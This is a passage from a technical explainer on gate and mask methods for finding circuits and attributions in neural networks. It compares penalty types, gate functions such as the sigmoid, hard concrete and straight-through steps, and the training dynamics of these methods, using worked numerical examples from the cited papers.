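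They also compared the heatmaps with those of ten other methods. One test used photographs in which a human-drawn box marks the object. For a box of n pixels, they measured the share of the n highest-scoring pixels that fell inside it. On ResNet-50, the share was 0.620 for the noise gates with a penalty weight of 10/k, 0.468 for the best alternative, and 0.167 for random scores. On VGG-16, an older classifier, the figures were 0.593, 0.441 and 0.167.

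Another test covered up the image tile by tile, once starting from the highest-scoring tiles and once from the lowest, and measured the area between the two accuracy curves. The noise gates came first in three of the four comparisons, but by small margins, such as 0.582 against 0.555. They also had an advantage because Schulz and colleagues chose the gates' settings by searching for the best score on this test, while the other methods used the settings their inventors recommended. The box test is therefore better evidence, although it checks whether the heatmap highlights the object, which may not be what the network was using.

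### What a cost of zero guarantees

Since the cost is an upper bound on the information a region passes, a region with zero cost passes none. Schulz and colleagues conclude that information from such a region is not necessary for the network's prediction. They say earlier heatmap methods couldn't guarantee this. If an earlier method's heatmap for a picture of a locomotive highlights only the tracks, the network's prediction may still depend on the locomotive.

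Schulz and colleagues state the limit of this guarantee in the next sentence: "Information from this area might still be used when no noise is added." Suppose a picture shows two dogs, and either one is enough for the network to classify it as "dog". The penalty favors closing the gates on one of them. That dog then has a penalty of zero and is unnecessary for the classification, but the original network may have used both. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard some of the evidence when an image contains several instances of the object.

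Two further conditions apply. First, the model must still make the prediction with the gates applied, or a zero cost means little. At a penalty of 1000/k or more, every region's score falls to zero, but so does the probability of the correct class. Second, the guarantee is for a cost of exactly zero. A sigmoid never produces a gate of exactly zero, so in practice the claim is about regions whose cost is very small. Whether it is small enough depends on how sensitive the later layers are, and closing those gates completely and running the model again tests this directly.

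### The same cost in a language model

Bian and colleagues use the information cost to find circuits in language models. Their objective is

loss = KL( full model's output ‖ gated model's output ) + λ·(information cost)

The first term also comes from the bottleneck. The lower bound on the information a circuit carries about the output rises as this KL divergence falls. Unlike the classification loss in the image experiments, this term doesn't reward closing a gate to block misleading evidence. The gates are the same for every prompt, so the average penalty for keeping a gate open applies.

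The published formula for the information cost contains an error, however. The appendix first derives the correct cost for one component, the same expression as above. It then averages over n components and simplifies the result to

−(ln A)/n + (A² + B² − 1)/(2n), with A = −Σ(1 − gᵢ) and B = Σ gᵢ(hᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ

This also appears in the main text as the training objective. The simplification replaces a sum of logarithms, Σ ln(1 − gᵢ), with the logarithm of a sum, which isn't equal to it. The minus sign in A causes a further problem, because the logarithm of a negative number isn't a real number. The simplification also squares the sums instead of adding up the squares, so in B one component above its mean can cancel another below its mean. The −1 should also appear once for every component.

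Dropping the minus sign doesn't rescue the formula. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, the two versions give these values if the heads' deviations from the mean are uncorrelated:

| Setting of all 144 gates | Correct average cost | Simplified formula, without the minus sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.443 | 18.1 |
| 0.99 | 4.595 | 0.49 |

The simplified formula penalizes closed gates more than open ones, so training on it would push the gates open. But Bian and colleagues report that strengthening the penalty lowered the average gate value, so they must have used a different formula in their experiments, most likely the per-component version. Anyone reimplementing the method from the paper should use that version.

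A single logarithm can be correct in a different setting. *Interpretable Prototype-based Graph Information Bottleneck* (Seo, Kim and Park, 2023) puts noise gates on the nodes of input graphs such as molecules. Its bound, taken from *Improving Subgraph Recognition with Variational Graph Information Bottleneck* (Yu, Cao and He, 2021), contains the logarithm of Σ(1 − gᵢ)², a sum that is positive unless every gate is fully open. This bound makes sense if the network adds all the nodes into one vector, because the variances of the independent noises then also add, and only the information in the total matters. In a transformer, later components can read different heads separately, so each head needs its own logarithm. Bian and colleagues follow Yu and colleagues in another proof, so their simplification may be an adaptation of this bound, but they don't say so.

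### Charging for the number of gates instead

The information penalty only makes sense for noise gates, because a half-open gate with a constant replacement removes no information. The other common penalties work with any replacement.

The simplest penalty is the sum of the gates, known as an *L1* penalty. Its slope is constant, so it pushes just as hard on a gate near zero and can close a weakly useful gate completely. It also pushes on useful gates, which is why head 1's gate in the toy layer settled at about 0.45 when the penalty's weight was 0.8. Schulz and colleagues contrast their approach, which minimises the information the mask passes, with earlier work by Jan Macdonald and colleagues, which minimised the mask's size.

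An *L0* penalty penalizes the number of non-zero gates. A gate at 0.1 adds as much to the penalty as one at 1, so the penalty doesn't shrink gates that stay in use. But the count also doesn't change when a gate moves from 0.9 to 0.8, so it provides no gradient. The usual solution is to make each gate random, with some probability of being exactly zero, as in the *hard concrete* distribution, and to penalize the expected number of non-zero gates, which changes smoothly.

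The difference between these penalties matters most when components are redundant. Suppose two heads always carry the same signal and a later layer adds their outputs. As long as the two gates sum to 1, the total signal has the same strength.

| Penalty | Gates at 1 and 0 | Gates at 0.9 and 0.1 | Gates at 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of gates (L1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Number of non-zero gates (L0) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
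| Information cost, nats per number | infinite | 2.23 | 0.89 |

The L1 penalty is the same for all three settings. The L0 penalty is lowest when one head is kept and the other is closed, which gives a small circuit but hides the fact that the second head could do the same job. The information penalty is lowest when both gates are half-open. With noise gates, this setting also halves the noise in the total compared with the first column. But a researcher who then keeps only gates above 0.6 would lose both heads, even though the signal they carry is essential.

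In a direct comparison on GPT-2, Bian and colleagues found that the information penalty worked better than an L0 penalty for all but very small circuits, though on only one task. Some methods also use the penalty to push gates in either direction. Nam and colleagues, for example, train one set of gates with a penalty that pushes them closed and another with a penalty that pushes them open.

### Setting a target size

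All these penalties need a price, and it's hard to know in advance how large a circuit a given price will produce. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, set the size and let training find the price. Let s be the *sparsity*, the share of edges removed so far, and t the target. They combine L0-style gates with the penalty

λ₁·(t − s) + λ₂·(t − s)²

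This is a *Lagrangian* term, the standard way to turn a constraint into part of a loss. Gradient descent trains the gates to lower the loss, while gradient ascent trains λ₁ and λ₂ to raise it. Suppose the target t is 0.95 and the sparsity s is 0.90. Since t − s is positive, ascent raises λ₁, which increases the penalty on open edges until enough of them close. If sparsity overshoots the target, t − s becomes negative and λ₁ falls. Once these updates balance, λ₁ is the penalty strength at which the circuit has the desired size.

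For GPT-2, Bhaskar and colleagues raise the target sparsity gradually from 0 over the first 2,500 of 3,000 training steps. They include the linear term because sparsity would otherwise tend to lag behind the moving target by a constant amount. High sparsity was hard to reach with edge gates alone, so they also gave each component a gate that can remove all of its outgoing edges at once.

Runs usually end slightly below the target sparsity, so Bhaskar and colleagues recommend setting it above 1, even though no circuit can lose more than 100% of its edges. But then t − s is always positive and the penalty for keeping a gate open rises throughout training, so the circuit's final size also depends on when training stops. Setting a target doesn't remove the need for tuning either. On a small transformer built to reverse lists, they found it easy to apply too little or too much pressure until they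 increased the number of steps to 6,000.

Still, a target size makes it easy to compare circuits of the same size. Bhaskar and colleagues trained GPT-2 circuits from 12 random starting points and got circuits of nearly identical size, but a typical pair shared 50% to 70% of the edges that appeared in either circuit. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) keeps the size constraint but first discards edges that score poorly on a quick gradient-based estimate, leaving fewer gates to train. The cutoff has to be lenient enough to keep edges that score low on their own but matter in combination with others.

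Choosing the circuit's size in advance also changes what the experiment measures. With a fixed penalty for each open gate, training determines how many gates stay open, and a task that needs more components will tend to have a larger circuit. If the researcher sets a target size instead, the result is how much of the behaviour survives at that size. Training removes edges the model needs if the target is too small for the task, and leaves some useless edges open if it is too large. To learn how large a circuit the task needs, the researcher has to repeat the training with several targets and see where faithfulness starts to drop.

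## Ways of keeping a gate between zero and one

A penalty discourages open gates, but it doesn't keep them between 0 and 1. Without an upper limit, training can raise a gate above 1 and amplify the component. For head 1 of the toy layer, with r = 1 and a penalty of 0.1 per unit of gate, the loss is lowest at a gate of 1.72. At that value, the head passes on 4.4 instead of 3, and Mary's probability rises from 0.82 to 0.95. The gated layer would then do the task better than the original, and the gate would show how to improve the layer rather than which parts the layer uses.

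A gate below 0 reverses the component's sign. Suppose another head adds 1 to the score for "John", and r is 0. At a gate of −1, the head subtracts 1 instead, so training could turn a head that was hurting the answer into one that helps. If the penalty is the plain sum of the gates, the gate on head 2, which makes no difference to the choice of name, would never settle, because the loss keeps falling as the gate goes to −1, −10 and −100. The information cost also requires an upper limit, because it contains ln(1 − g), which has no real value for gates above 1.

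Even when gates are bounded, closing one can make layer normalisation amplify everything else in the stream, by 15% in the earlier example. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) searches for circuits in vision transformers and prevents this amplification by making each normalisation divide by at least as much as it does in the full model on the same input.

A gate value above 1 is occasionally useful. If two components carry the same signal, one of them at double strength can replace both. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers did this by hand for a circuit that counts brackets, deleting redundant parts and rescaling the rest. They warn that this calls for caution because it can hide cases where one part does several jobs. A gate bounded at 1 can't double a component's strength, so the resulting circuit may contain both copies.

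### The sigmoid

The most familiar way to bound a gate is to train an unbounded number a, the *gate logit*, and compute the gate from it:

g = sigmoid(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a))

By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to a is its slope with respect to g multiplied by g(1 − g). This factor is 0.25 for a half-open gate and shrinks towards both ends:

| Gate logit a | −5 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
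| Gate g | 0.0067 | 0.119 | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.9933 |
| Slope of the gate, g(1 − g) | 0.0066 | 0.105 | 0.25 | 0.105 | 0.0066 |
| Slope of the average information cost in a | 0.0001 | 0.039 | 0.5 | 0.961 | 1.000 |

When the logit a is 5, where Schulz and colleagues start their gates, a given small change in it moves the gate 38 times less than when a is 0. This is a usual problem with sigmoids, and it means that training on the task barely moves a gate that is near zero or one, even if the gate should be at the other end.

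The last row is the slope of the information penalty, g/(1 − g) + 2g, multiplied by g(1 − g), which gives 3g² − 2g³. As the gate opens fully, the penalty goes to infinity, but its downward pull on the logit approaches 1 (times λ). So the information penalty keeps pulling a nearly open gate down at full strength, while the task's upward pull fades. An L1 penalty has slope g(1 − g) in a, so its pull fades along with the task's and the gate moves slowly.

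A sigmoid never reaches exactly 0 or 1. This suits the information penalty, which is infinite at 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, the sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 from a logit a of about 17, so it is safer to compute −ln(1 − g) as the equivalent ln(1 + e^a). Never reaching 0 is a drawback for finding a circuit, because every component still contributes a little.

One remedy is to divide the logit a by a *temperature* T, so that g = sigmoid(a/T), and lower T during training. A logit of 0.5 gives a gate of 0.62 at T = 1 and 0.993 at T = 0.1. The gates end up close to 0 or 1, but the slope becomes g(1 − g)/T, which at low T is large for gates near 0.5 (2.5 at T = 0.1 and a = 0) and small for the rest, so gates that are near the wrong value when T gets low will mostly stay there.

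### Sigmoids that share a budget

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, keep the sigmoid but make the gates add up to a chosen number. Each component has a score S, and the gates are

g = sigmoid(S + c), with the same c for every component, chosen so that the gates sum to k

A simple numerical search finds c. For three heads with scores of 1, 0 and −1 and a budget of k = 1, c ≈ −0.80 and the gates are 0.55, 0.31 and 0.14. With k = 2, c ≈ +0.80 and the gates are 0.86, 0.69 and 0.45. The method is named after nested Russian dolls because every gate rises with the budget and the order of the gates never changes.

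Because the sum is fixed, raising one component's score opens its gate and closes the others by the same total. The gate opens at the rate w(1 − w/W), where w is g(1 − g) for that component and W is the sum of w over all components. The fixed sum makes a penalty on open gates unnecessary. Arora and colleagues draw a new k at random at every training step, between 1 and one less than the number of components. This produces a single ranking from which a researcher can take a circuit of any size.

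All the scores start at 0, so every gate starts at k/n for n components, and the model runs on the same blend of real and replacement activations at every component. Averaging over k then means averaging over blends, from almost all replacement to almost all real. Arora and colleagues prove that one step of plain gradient descent from this point gives, on average, the same scores as a version of integrated gradients, an established method that averages the slope of the output along the line between two inputs. Later training steps can improve on that estimate.

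The method was first on the public leaderboard of the MIB benchmark when the paper came out, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. In the paper's own tests, it also beat two other kinds of trained mask, a sigmoid with a falling temperature and the hard concrete gates described below. That comparison doesn't show that the shared budget is the better gate function, because the method also trains on all circuit sizes at once, while the other two need a new run for every size. Scoring replaces components completely, whereas training used only partial gates, but the good scores suggest that this mismatch did little harm to the ranking.

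### Clipping after the step and clamping before it

The gate can also be the trained number itself. After each update, the experimenter moves any value outside the range back to the nearest end:

g ← min(1, max(0, g − η·slope of the loss)), where η is the learning rate

The slope with respect to the trained number now equals the slope with respect to the gate everywhere in the range. A gate can reach exactly 0 or exactly 1 and leave again. For example, if g is 0.05, η is 0.1 and the slope is +1, the update gives −0.05, which is clipped to 0. If the slope is −1 on the next batch of prompts, the gate rises to 0.1.

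The experimenter can instead apply the same function inside the forward pass, training an unbounded parameter a and computing the gate as g = min(1, max(0, a)), which is known as a *hard sigmoid*. The first update again takes a to −0.05 and the gate to 0. But the hard sigmoid is flat below 0, so the slope with respect to a is now zero regardless of the task loss. One unlucky batch has closed the gate permanently, unless momentum or weight decay moves a back into range. The function is also flat above 1, where neither the task loss nor the penalty can lower the gate.

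Clipping after the step avoids this problem, but the information penalty has an infinite slope at g = 1, so anyone using both has to clip slightly below 1. Clipping also doesn't discourage intermediate values, so an L1 penalty can still leave head 1's gate half-open, as it can with a sigmoid.

### Hard concrete: random gates with exact ends

The L0 penalty needs gates that can be exactly zero and still have a useful gradient. A gate sampled as 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise can be exactly zero, but the sample has no gradient with respect to that probability, and estimates from many samples are very noisy. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) proposed the *hard concrete* gate to avoid this problem. Louizos et al. trained the weights along with the gates, aiming to shrink networks during training. Many of the later mask methods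 in interpretability use the same gate on a frozen model.

The calculation starts from a random number u, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and has three steps:

s = sigmoid((ln u − ln(1 − u) + a)/β)

s̄ = s·(ζ − γ) + γ

g = min(1, max(0, s̄))

The first line gives a random number strictly between 0 and 1, with more of its probability near the ends when β is below 1. (Its distribution is the *concrete* distribution, hence the name.) The second line stretches the range a little past both ends, and the third clips off what sticks out. Louizos and colleagues use a temperature β of 2/3 and stretch the range from γ = −0.1 to ζ = 1.1. For a gate logit of 0, four draws might go like this:

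| u | s | Stretched | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.219 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.964 | 1.057 | 1 |

All the randomness comes from u, so for a fixed u the gate is a deterministic function of a, and gradient descent can use its slope. That slope is (ζ − γ)·s(1 − s)/β, or 1.8·s(1 − s) with these settings, when the gate is strictly between 0 and 1, and zero when the gate is exactly 0 or 1.

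This is the same flat region where hard sigmoid gates got stuck, but here the gate gets a new u at every step. A gate that is 0 at one step may be 0.2 at the next, and the gradient of the task loss can then update it. Louizos and colleagues plot the average gate against the logit and find that the noise smooths the hard sigmoid into a curve close to an ordinary sigmoid.

The chance that a gate isn't zero has an exact formula:

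P(g ≠ 0) = sigmoid(a − β·ln(−γ/ζ)) = sigmoid(a + 1.60)

The L0 penalty adds up these probabilities over the gates. If a gate controls a group of parameters, Louizos and colleagues multiply its probability by the size of the group, so a gate on a whole MLP block would add far more to the penalty than a gate on one neuron.

| Gate logit | Exactly 0 | In between | Exactly 1 | Gate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
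| −4 | 91.7% | 7.9% | 0.4% | 0 |
| −2 | 59.9% | 37.4% | 2.7% | 0.043 |
| 0 | 16.8% | 66.4% | 16.8% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.7% | 37.4% | 59.9% | 0.957 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 7.9% | 91.7% | 1 |

The last column gives the fixed gate value that Louizos and colleagues use after training. They omit the noise, then stretch and clip sigmoid(a) directly, so the value is exactly 0 for any logit below −2.40. During training, a gate with a logit just under that limit was still at least partly open in 31% of draws. The final circuit was therefore rarely or never run as a whole during training, and its faithfulness has to be measured separately.

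The table also shows where the method usually fails. At a logit of −4, the task affects the gate in only 8% of draws, while the penalty's slope applies at every step, so a gate that closes too early has little chance of reopening. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI's researchers tried hard concrete gates on a model's weights. With a strong penalty, the model often switched off all its weights and stopped learning, so they had to put a floor under the penalty. Even then, the loss was slightly higher at every level of sparsity than with their own method, which keeps the largest weights in each matrix. They also tried hard concrete gates for finding circuits and couldn't beat the step function described next.

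### Step functions with a borrowed slope

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* uses only gates that are exactly 0 or 1. Each node (here a single neuron or channel) has a trained parameter τ, and its gate is 1 if τ is above 0 and 0 otherwise. Every forward pass in training is therefore a hard ablation, so the model runs the same way in training as in testing.

A step function is flat everywhere except at the jump, so it has no useful slope. In the backward pass, which computes the slopes, the researchers instead use the slope of a sigmoid at τ as a *surrogate gradient*. The best-known version, the *straight-through* estimator, is cruder and treats the step as if it had a slope of 1.

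They also clip τ to between −1 and 1 after every update. At a temperature of 1, the starting point of their search for good settings, the borrowed slope is 0.25 at the threshold and 0.197 at the limits. Clipping therefore stops a node from drifting so far from the threshold that it no longer responds.

The borrowed slope is biased, as Louizos and colleagues point out for the straight-through version, because it isn't the slope of anything the model computed. For example, closing head 1's gate raises the task loss by 0.77, so the head is worth keeping if the penalty for an open gate is 0.5. But the slope of the task loss at an open gate is only 0.36 per unit of gate, less than the penalty, so training lowers τ until the gate closes. At a closed gate the slope is 1.24, more than the penalty, so training raises τ again. The gate flips back and forth for any penalty between 0.36 and 1.24, and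 whether it ends up open depends on when training stops. With a penalty of 0.5, a gate that could take any value would settle at 0.80.

A learning rate that falls to zero, which the OpenAI team uses, makes the flipping rarer but doesn't correct the bias. After training, they rank the nodes and search for the number that just meets the target loss, rather than relying on the final on/off pattern. This number is sometimes very different from the number training had left open. The resulting circuits are often badly calibrated, either overconfident or underconfident, so the team also fits a final rescaling and shift of the output scores. They say it's unclear whether this is principled.

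The method also needs a lot of tuning. The researchers tuned the learning rate, penalty, temperature and other settings separately for each combination of model and task, using 256 pruning runs for each combination. Results were generally poor in the first rounds and much better by the end.

Zhang uses the same kind of on/off mask on the 74,160 nodes of a vision transformer, with a penalty of sigmoid(τ) for each node. The total penalty only loosely approximates the number of open nodes. A node with τ = 3 receives 0.95 of the maximum penalty and one with τ = 0.1 receives 0.52, even though both are fully open and the model's output is the same. The penalty therefore pushes open nodes towards the threshold, where a small change can close them. Zhang partly avoids this problem by ranking the nodes afterwards and cutting every circuit to the smallest size that reaches a common level of agreement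 with its model.

### Masks that select exactly k

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* replaces the threshold with a ranking. Every candidate head has a soft score s = sigmoid(w/T), where w is its trained logit, and the 32 heads with the highest scores get a mask of 1. The paper writes the mask as

m = hard(s) + s − stopgrad(s)

Here hard(s) is 1 for the selected heads and 0 for the others, and "stopgrad" marks a value the backward pass treats as constant. In the forward pass, the last two terms cancel, so the model runs with a mask of exactly 0 or 1. In the backward pass, only the middle term has a slope, which is s(1 − s)/T.

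Heads outside the selection also get a gradient, which estimates how the loss would change if their masks began to rise. A useful head's score can therefore increase while the head is switched off, and the head can eventually replace one of the 32 selected heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, the candidates are the 128 heads of four layers. The temperature falls from 1.0 to 0.1 over training, which separates the scores more sharply as the selection stabilizes.

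The size of the mask never changes, so no penalty is necessary. But k must be set in advance, and in the paper it was chosen on validation data. If k is too large, useless heads stay in the mask. The borrowed slope is also still biased. Two heads on either side of the cutoff can keep trading places because each head's slope depends on whether it is in the mask, which is also why head 1 flips above.

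### A gate value as a floor

*Parameter decomposition* uses gates to split a model's weights into parts that the model uses on different inputs. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) writes each weight matrix as a sum of matrices that each respond to one direction in the input and write to one direction in the output. A small trained network predicts a gate value g for each of these parts from how strongly the current input activates it, so the gates change from one input to the next.

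The value g isn't the gate that the part receives. It is the lowest setting that the part should be able to tolerate. The actual mask is

m = g + (1 − g)·r, with r drawn evenly between 0 and 1

So m lies between g and 1. A part with g = 1 always runs at full strength. If g = 0, the part runs at a random strength, and the model's output should stay the same whatever that strength is. The slope of m with respect to g is 1 − r, which averages one half.

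If head 1 of the toy layer has a floor of 0 and its replacement is zero, Mary's probability can land anywhere from 0.18 to 0.82. A floor of 0.9 keeps it above 0.76. Training lowers a penalty on the floors g, the sum of |g|^p for some positive p, to find the lowest floors that leave the output intact.

This makes shrinkage less harmful than it is for an ordinary gate. If the penalty pulls an important part's gate down to 0.95, an ordinary gate weakens the part by 5% on every run. With a floor of 0.95, the part may be weakened by anything from 0 to 5%. Too large a penalty still does damage. In one of the toy networks that Bushnaq and colleagues built to test the method, it pushed values that should have been 1 far below that, and the masked network no longer matched the original.

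The random masks also detect heads that cancel each other out, which ordinary gates miss. Suppose one head adds 2 to Mary's score and another subtracts 2. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that trains ordinary gates will close both. With random masks of 0.2 and 0.9, the first head adds 0.4 and the second subtracts 1.8, which changes the answer, so both heads need high values. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extend the method to a small language model with 67 million parameters in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They defend this stricter standard, under which parts that can be removed together but not separately count as important. The standard is right for finding the parts a model uses, but not for finding only the parts it needs to produce the output, because the model uses this pair without needing it.

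Random draws rarely remove many parts at once. With 20 parts whose floor is 0, the chance that all 20 masks fall below 0.1 in one draw is 1 in 10²⁰. Training would almost never include the case that matters most for a circuit, in which everything outside it is removed. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* therefore adds masks chosen by gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible within the permitted range. A low loss under these masks is much stronger evidence than a low loss under random ones, though gradient ascent may still miss the worst case.

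### The leaky hard sigmoid

The floor has to be able to reach exactly 0 and exactly 1, which is why Bushnaq and colleagues compute it with a hard sigmoid rather than a plain one. To keep the flat regions from trapping it, they give them a slight slope. There are two versions:

| Input x | Below 0 | 0 to 1 | Above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-leaky | 0.01·x | x | 1 |
| Upper-leaky | 0 | x | 1 + 0.01·(x − 1) |

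The masks use the lower-leaky version so that a part closed by mistake can open again. Only the pressure to reproduce the output can open it, and that pressure reaches x through the mask. The penalty uses the upper-leaky version so that it can pull down a part left open by mistake, even when x is above 1. Both functions are flat at their other ends, so the penalty doesn't keep pushing x further below 0 once a part is closed.

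The 2025 version applied the lower leak in the forward pass, so an input of −1 gave a floor of −0.01. Parts could then run at a slightly negative strength, which is the sign reversal that bounds are meant to prevent. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* fixes this with a straight-through estimator, which uses the ordinary hard sigmoid in the forward pass, so that no mask falls below 0, and applies the leak only in the backward pass. The backward pass therefore again relies on a substitute slope, but this one is a hundredth of the hard sigmoid's slope in its linear region and is used only where the true slope is zero.

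### Choosing a form

| Form | Slope of the gate | Exact 0 and 1? | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | g(1 − g) | No | Gates near the ends hardly move |
| Sigmoids with a shared budget | g(1 − g), less the effect of the budget | No | Trains on blends, but the test uses full ablation |
| Clipping after each step | 1 | Yes | Infinite slope at 1 with the information cost |
| Hard sigmoid in the forward pass | 1 inside the range, 0 outside | Yes | One bad step can trap a gate |
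| Hard concrete | 1.8·s(1 − s) between the ends, otherwise 0 | Yes | Noisy, and closed gates rarely reopen |
| Step with a surrogate slope | Borrowed from a sigmoid | Nothing else | Biased, with gates that flip |
| Exactly k | Borrowed from a sigmoid | Nothing else | Includes k heads however many matter |
| Leaky hard sigmoid as a floor | 1 inside the range, 0.01 at the leaky end | Yes | Random masks rarely test full removal |

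The plain sigmoid is the obvious choice for measuring how much information passes through a noise gate, since the penalty already rules out a gate of exactly 1. Sigmoids with a shared budget suit a researcher who wants a ranking and hasn't decided how large the circuit should be. An exact-k mask directly gives a circuit of a size fixed in advance, while with hard concrete gates or step functions, the number of components that stay depends on the penalty. If there is enough computing power to tune them, step functions have the advantage that training runs the same kind of on/off circuit the researcher will later test. Random masks above a floor are the most demanding option, and are worth using mainly to support the claim that the model can do without any combination of the unneeded parts.

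The published comparisons between these forms are weak evidence for any stronger conclusion. OpenAI's researchers found their step function better than hard concrete gates, and Arora and colleagues found their shared budget better than both hard concrete gates and a cooling sigmoid. In each case the paper's own method did better, and the methods differed in more than the gate function.

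## How gates move during training

Gradient descent moves a gate according to its slope, the rate at which the loss changes as the gate opens. The gated output is z = g·h + (1 − g)·r, so opening the gate slightly moves z in the direction h − r. By the chain rule,

slope of the loss in g = (slope of the loss at z)·(h − r)

For a head, both factors are vectors and their product is a dot product. If one gate serves a whole dataset, its slope is the average of the slopes for the prompts in the batch. For a sigmoid gate, the slope with respect to the logit again has the extra factor g(1 − g).

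In the toy layer with r = 1, when the gate is open, the loss falls at a rate of 0.18 per unit of output from head 1. Since h − r is 2, the slope of the loss with respect to the gate is −0.18 × 2 = −0.36. A slope near zero can mean that later layers make little use of the component or that the replacement is close to the real activation.

### One slope is attribution patching

With every gate open, z equals h, and the negative of the slope is a first-order estimate of how much closing the gate would increase the loss. *Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, uses this estimate to score components without training any gates. The edge version that Li and Janson test keeps the edges with the largest estimates. Michel and colleagues' 2019 head scores use the same slope, with zero as the replacement value.

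For head 1, the estimate is less than half the actual increase in loss. If the loss is instead the KL divergence from the full model's output, the estimate is zero for every gate, because the divergence is at its minimum when all the gates are open and every slope there is zero. Yet closing head 1 raises the divergence by 0.41 nats. Attribution patching therefore needs a different measure, such as the difference between two logits. Gate training can still use the divergence, because the penalty moves the gates away from fully open and the slopes are then no longer zero.

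Training also recomputes each slope as the other gates move. Suppose the toy layer contains a copy of head 1, and r is now zero. Each of the two heads then adds 3 to Mary's score when open and nothing when closed.

| Situation | Slope for head 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both open | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| Copy closed | −0.55 | 0.20 |
| Both closed | −2.45 | 1.70 |

Attribution patching measures only the first row and gives both heads a score of 0.03. Discarding all components that score below 0.1 therefore removes both heads, and the model can no longer produce the answer. During training, the slope for head 1 grows 17-fold once the gate on its copy has closed, which is usually enough to keep head 1's gate open.

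### Ten steps from an open start

Schulz and colleagues chose a starting logit of 5 so that the network works almost normally at first. They take 10 steps at a learning rate of 1 with Adam, the usual optimiser for neural networks. Adam divides each slope by a running estimate of its typical size, so a parameter with tiny but consistent slopes still moves by roughly the learning rate at every step. Adam also uses momentum, so each step follows an average of recent slopes.

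These settings can be tried on the original toy layer, with the average information cost at a price of 0.1 per nat and each replacement fixed at its mean to leave out the noise:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 (needed) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Head 2 (not needed) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

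The two gates are almost indistinguishable for four steps. At a logit of 5 the sigmoid is *saturated*, or nearly flat, so the task pulls on head 1 with a strength of only 0.0025, against 0.1 for the penalty. The gate therefore starts to close however important the head is. The two pulls balance at a gate value of about 0.78, but momentum carries head 1's gate down to 0.52 before it recovers. The gate is at 0.79 and still rising when the run ends, and an eleventh step would take it to 0.84, so its final value depends partly on when training stopped.

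Schulz and colleagues' usual penalty is 10 divided by the number of gates, and the layer has hundreds of thousands of gates, so plain gradient descent with the same learning rate would hardly move a useless gate in ten steps. Adam changes the gate's logit by about 1 per step, so ten steps can take it from 5 to about −5 at best. A useless gate therefore ends up near 0.02 rather than at zero.

Schulz and colleagues chose the learning rate and the number of steps by searching over rates from 0.03 to 10 and from 1 to 100 steps. They also blur the gates across neighbouring positions during training. Without the blurring, the gates form a grid pattern, because some later layers skip positions at regular intervals and the gates overfit to the positions those layers use.

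### Longer runs on language models

Bian and colleagues also use sigmoid gates and Adam, but they take many more, much smaller steps. For attention heads, they train for 1,300 epochs (passes through the training data) at a learning rate of 0.05. For edges, they train for 3,000 epochs at 0.1, with a 200-step *warm-up* during which the learning rate rises from a low value. Warm-up is a common precaution with Adam, because its first steps are full-sized even if the slopes are mostly noise.

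Even one update per epoch could move a head's logit by about 65 in total, so the distance it has to travel is not a constraint. A smaller learning rate also reduces the overshoot seen in the toy run, because the slopes can change before momentum carries the gate far.

Bian and colleagues varied the penalty weight in experiments on the task of choosing the right name. A heavier penalty gave a lower average gate after the same number of steps, but a larger KL divergence from the full model. They describe this as a trade-off for the user to settle. They set the weight to 1 for heads and between 0.01 and 1 for edges, choosing higher values when they wanted smaller circuits.

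The comparison holds the number of steps fixed, so it doesn't separate two effects of a heavier penalty, which changes where the gates settle and can also make them settle sooner. A run with a light penalty may have a high average gate because the model relies on the gated components or because the gates are still moving. Continuing each run until the average stops changing would separate the two effects.

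### Noise in the slope

With a noise gate, h − r changes at every draw, and the slope changes with it. For example, the version of head 1 that outputs either 3 or −1 has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. On a sentence where it outputs 3, the slope at an open gate is −0.18·(3 − ε), where ε is noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the head's output. The slope then has a mean of −0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.36. In about 16% of draws, ε is above 3 and the slope has the wrong sign, so training lowers a gate it should raise.

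Schulz and colleagues reduce this problem by copying the image 10 times and giving each copy different noise. In the toy case, averaging 10 draws cuts the standard deviation to 0.12, and the sign is wrong less than once in 1,000 times. Each image then takes 100 network evaluations in total. Even so, they report that heatmaps of the same image can vary slightly from run to run. Gates shared across a dataset already get some of this averaging, since every batch contains many prompts with separate noise.

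A constant replacement adds no noise, but resampled activations do. If the component is near zero on most inputs and large on a few, resampled draws can fall further outside the usual range of h − r than matched noise would.

### When every gate closes

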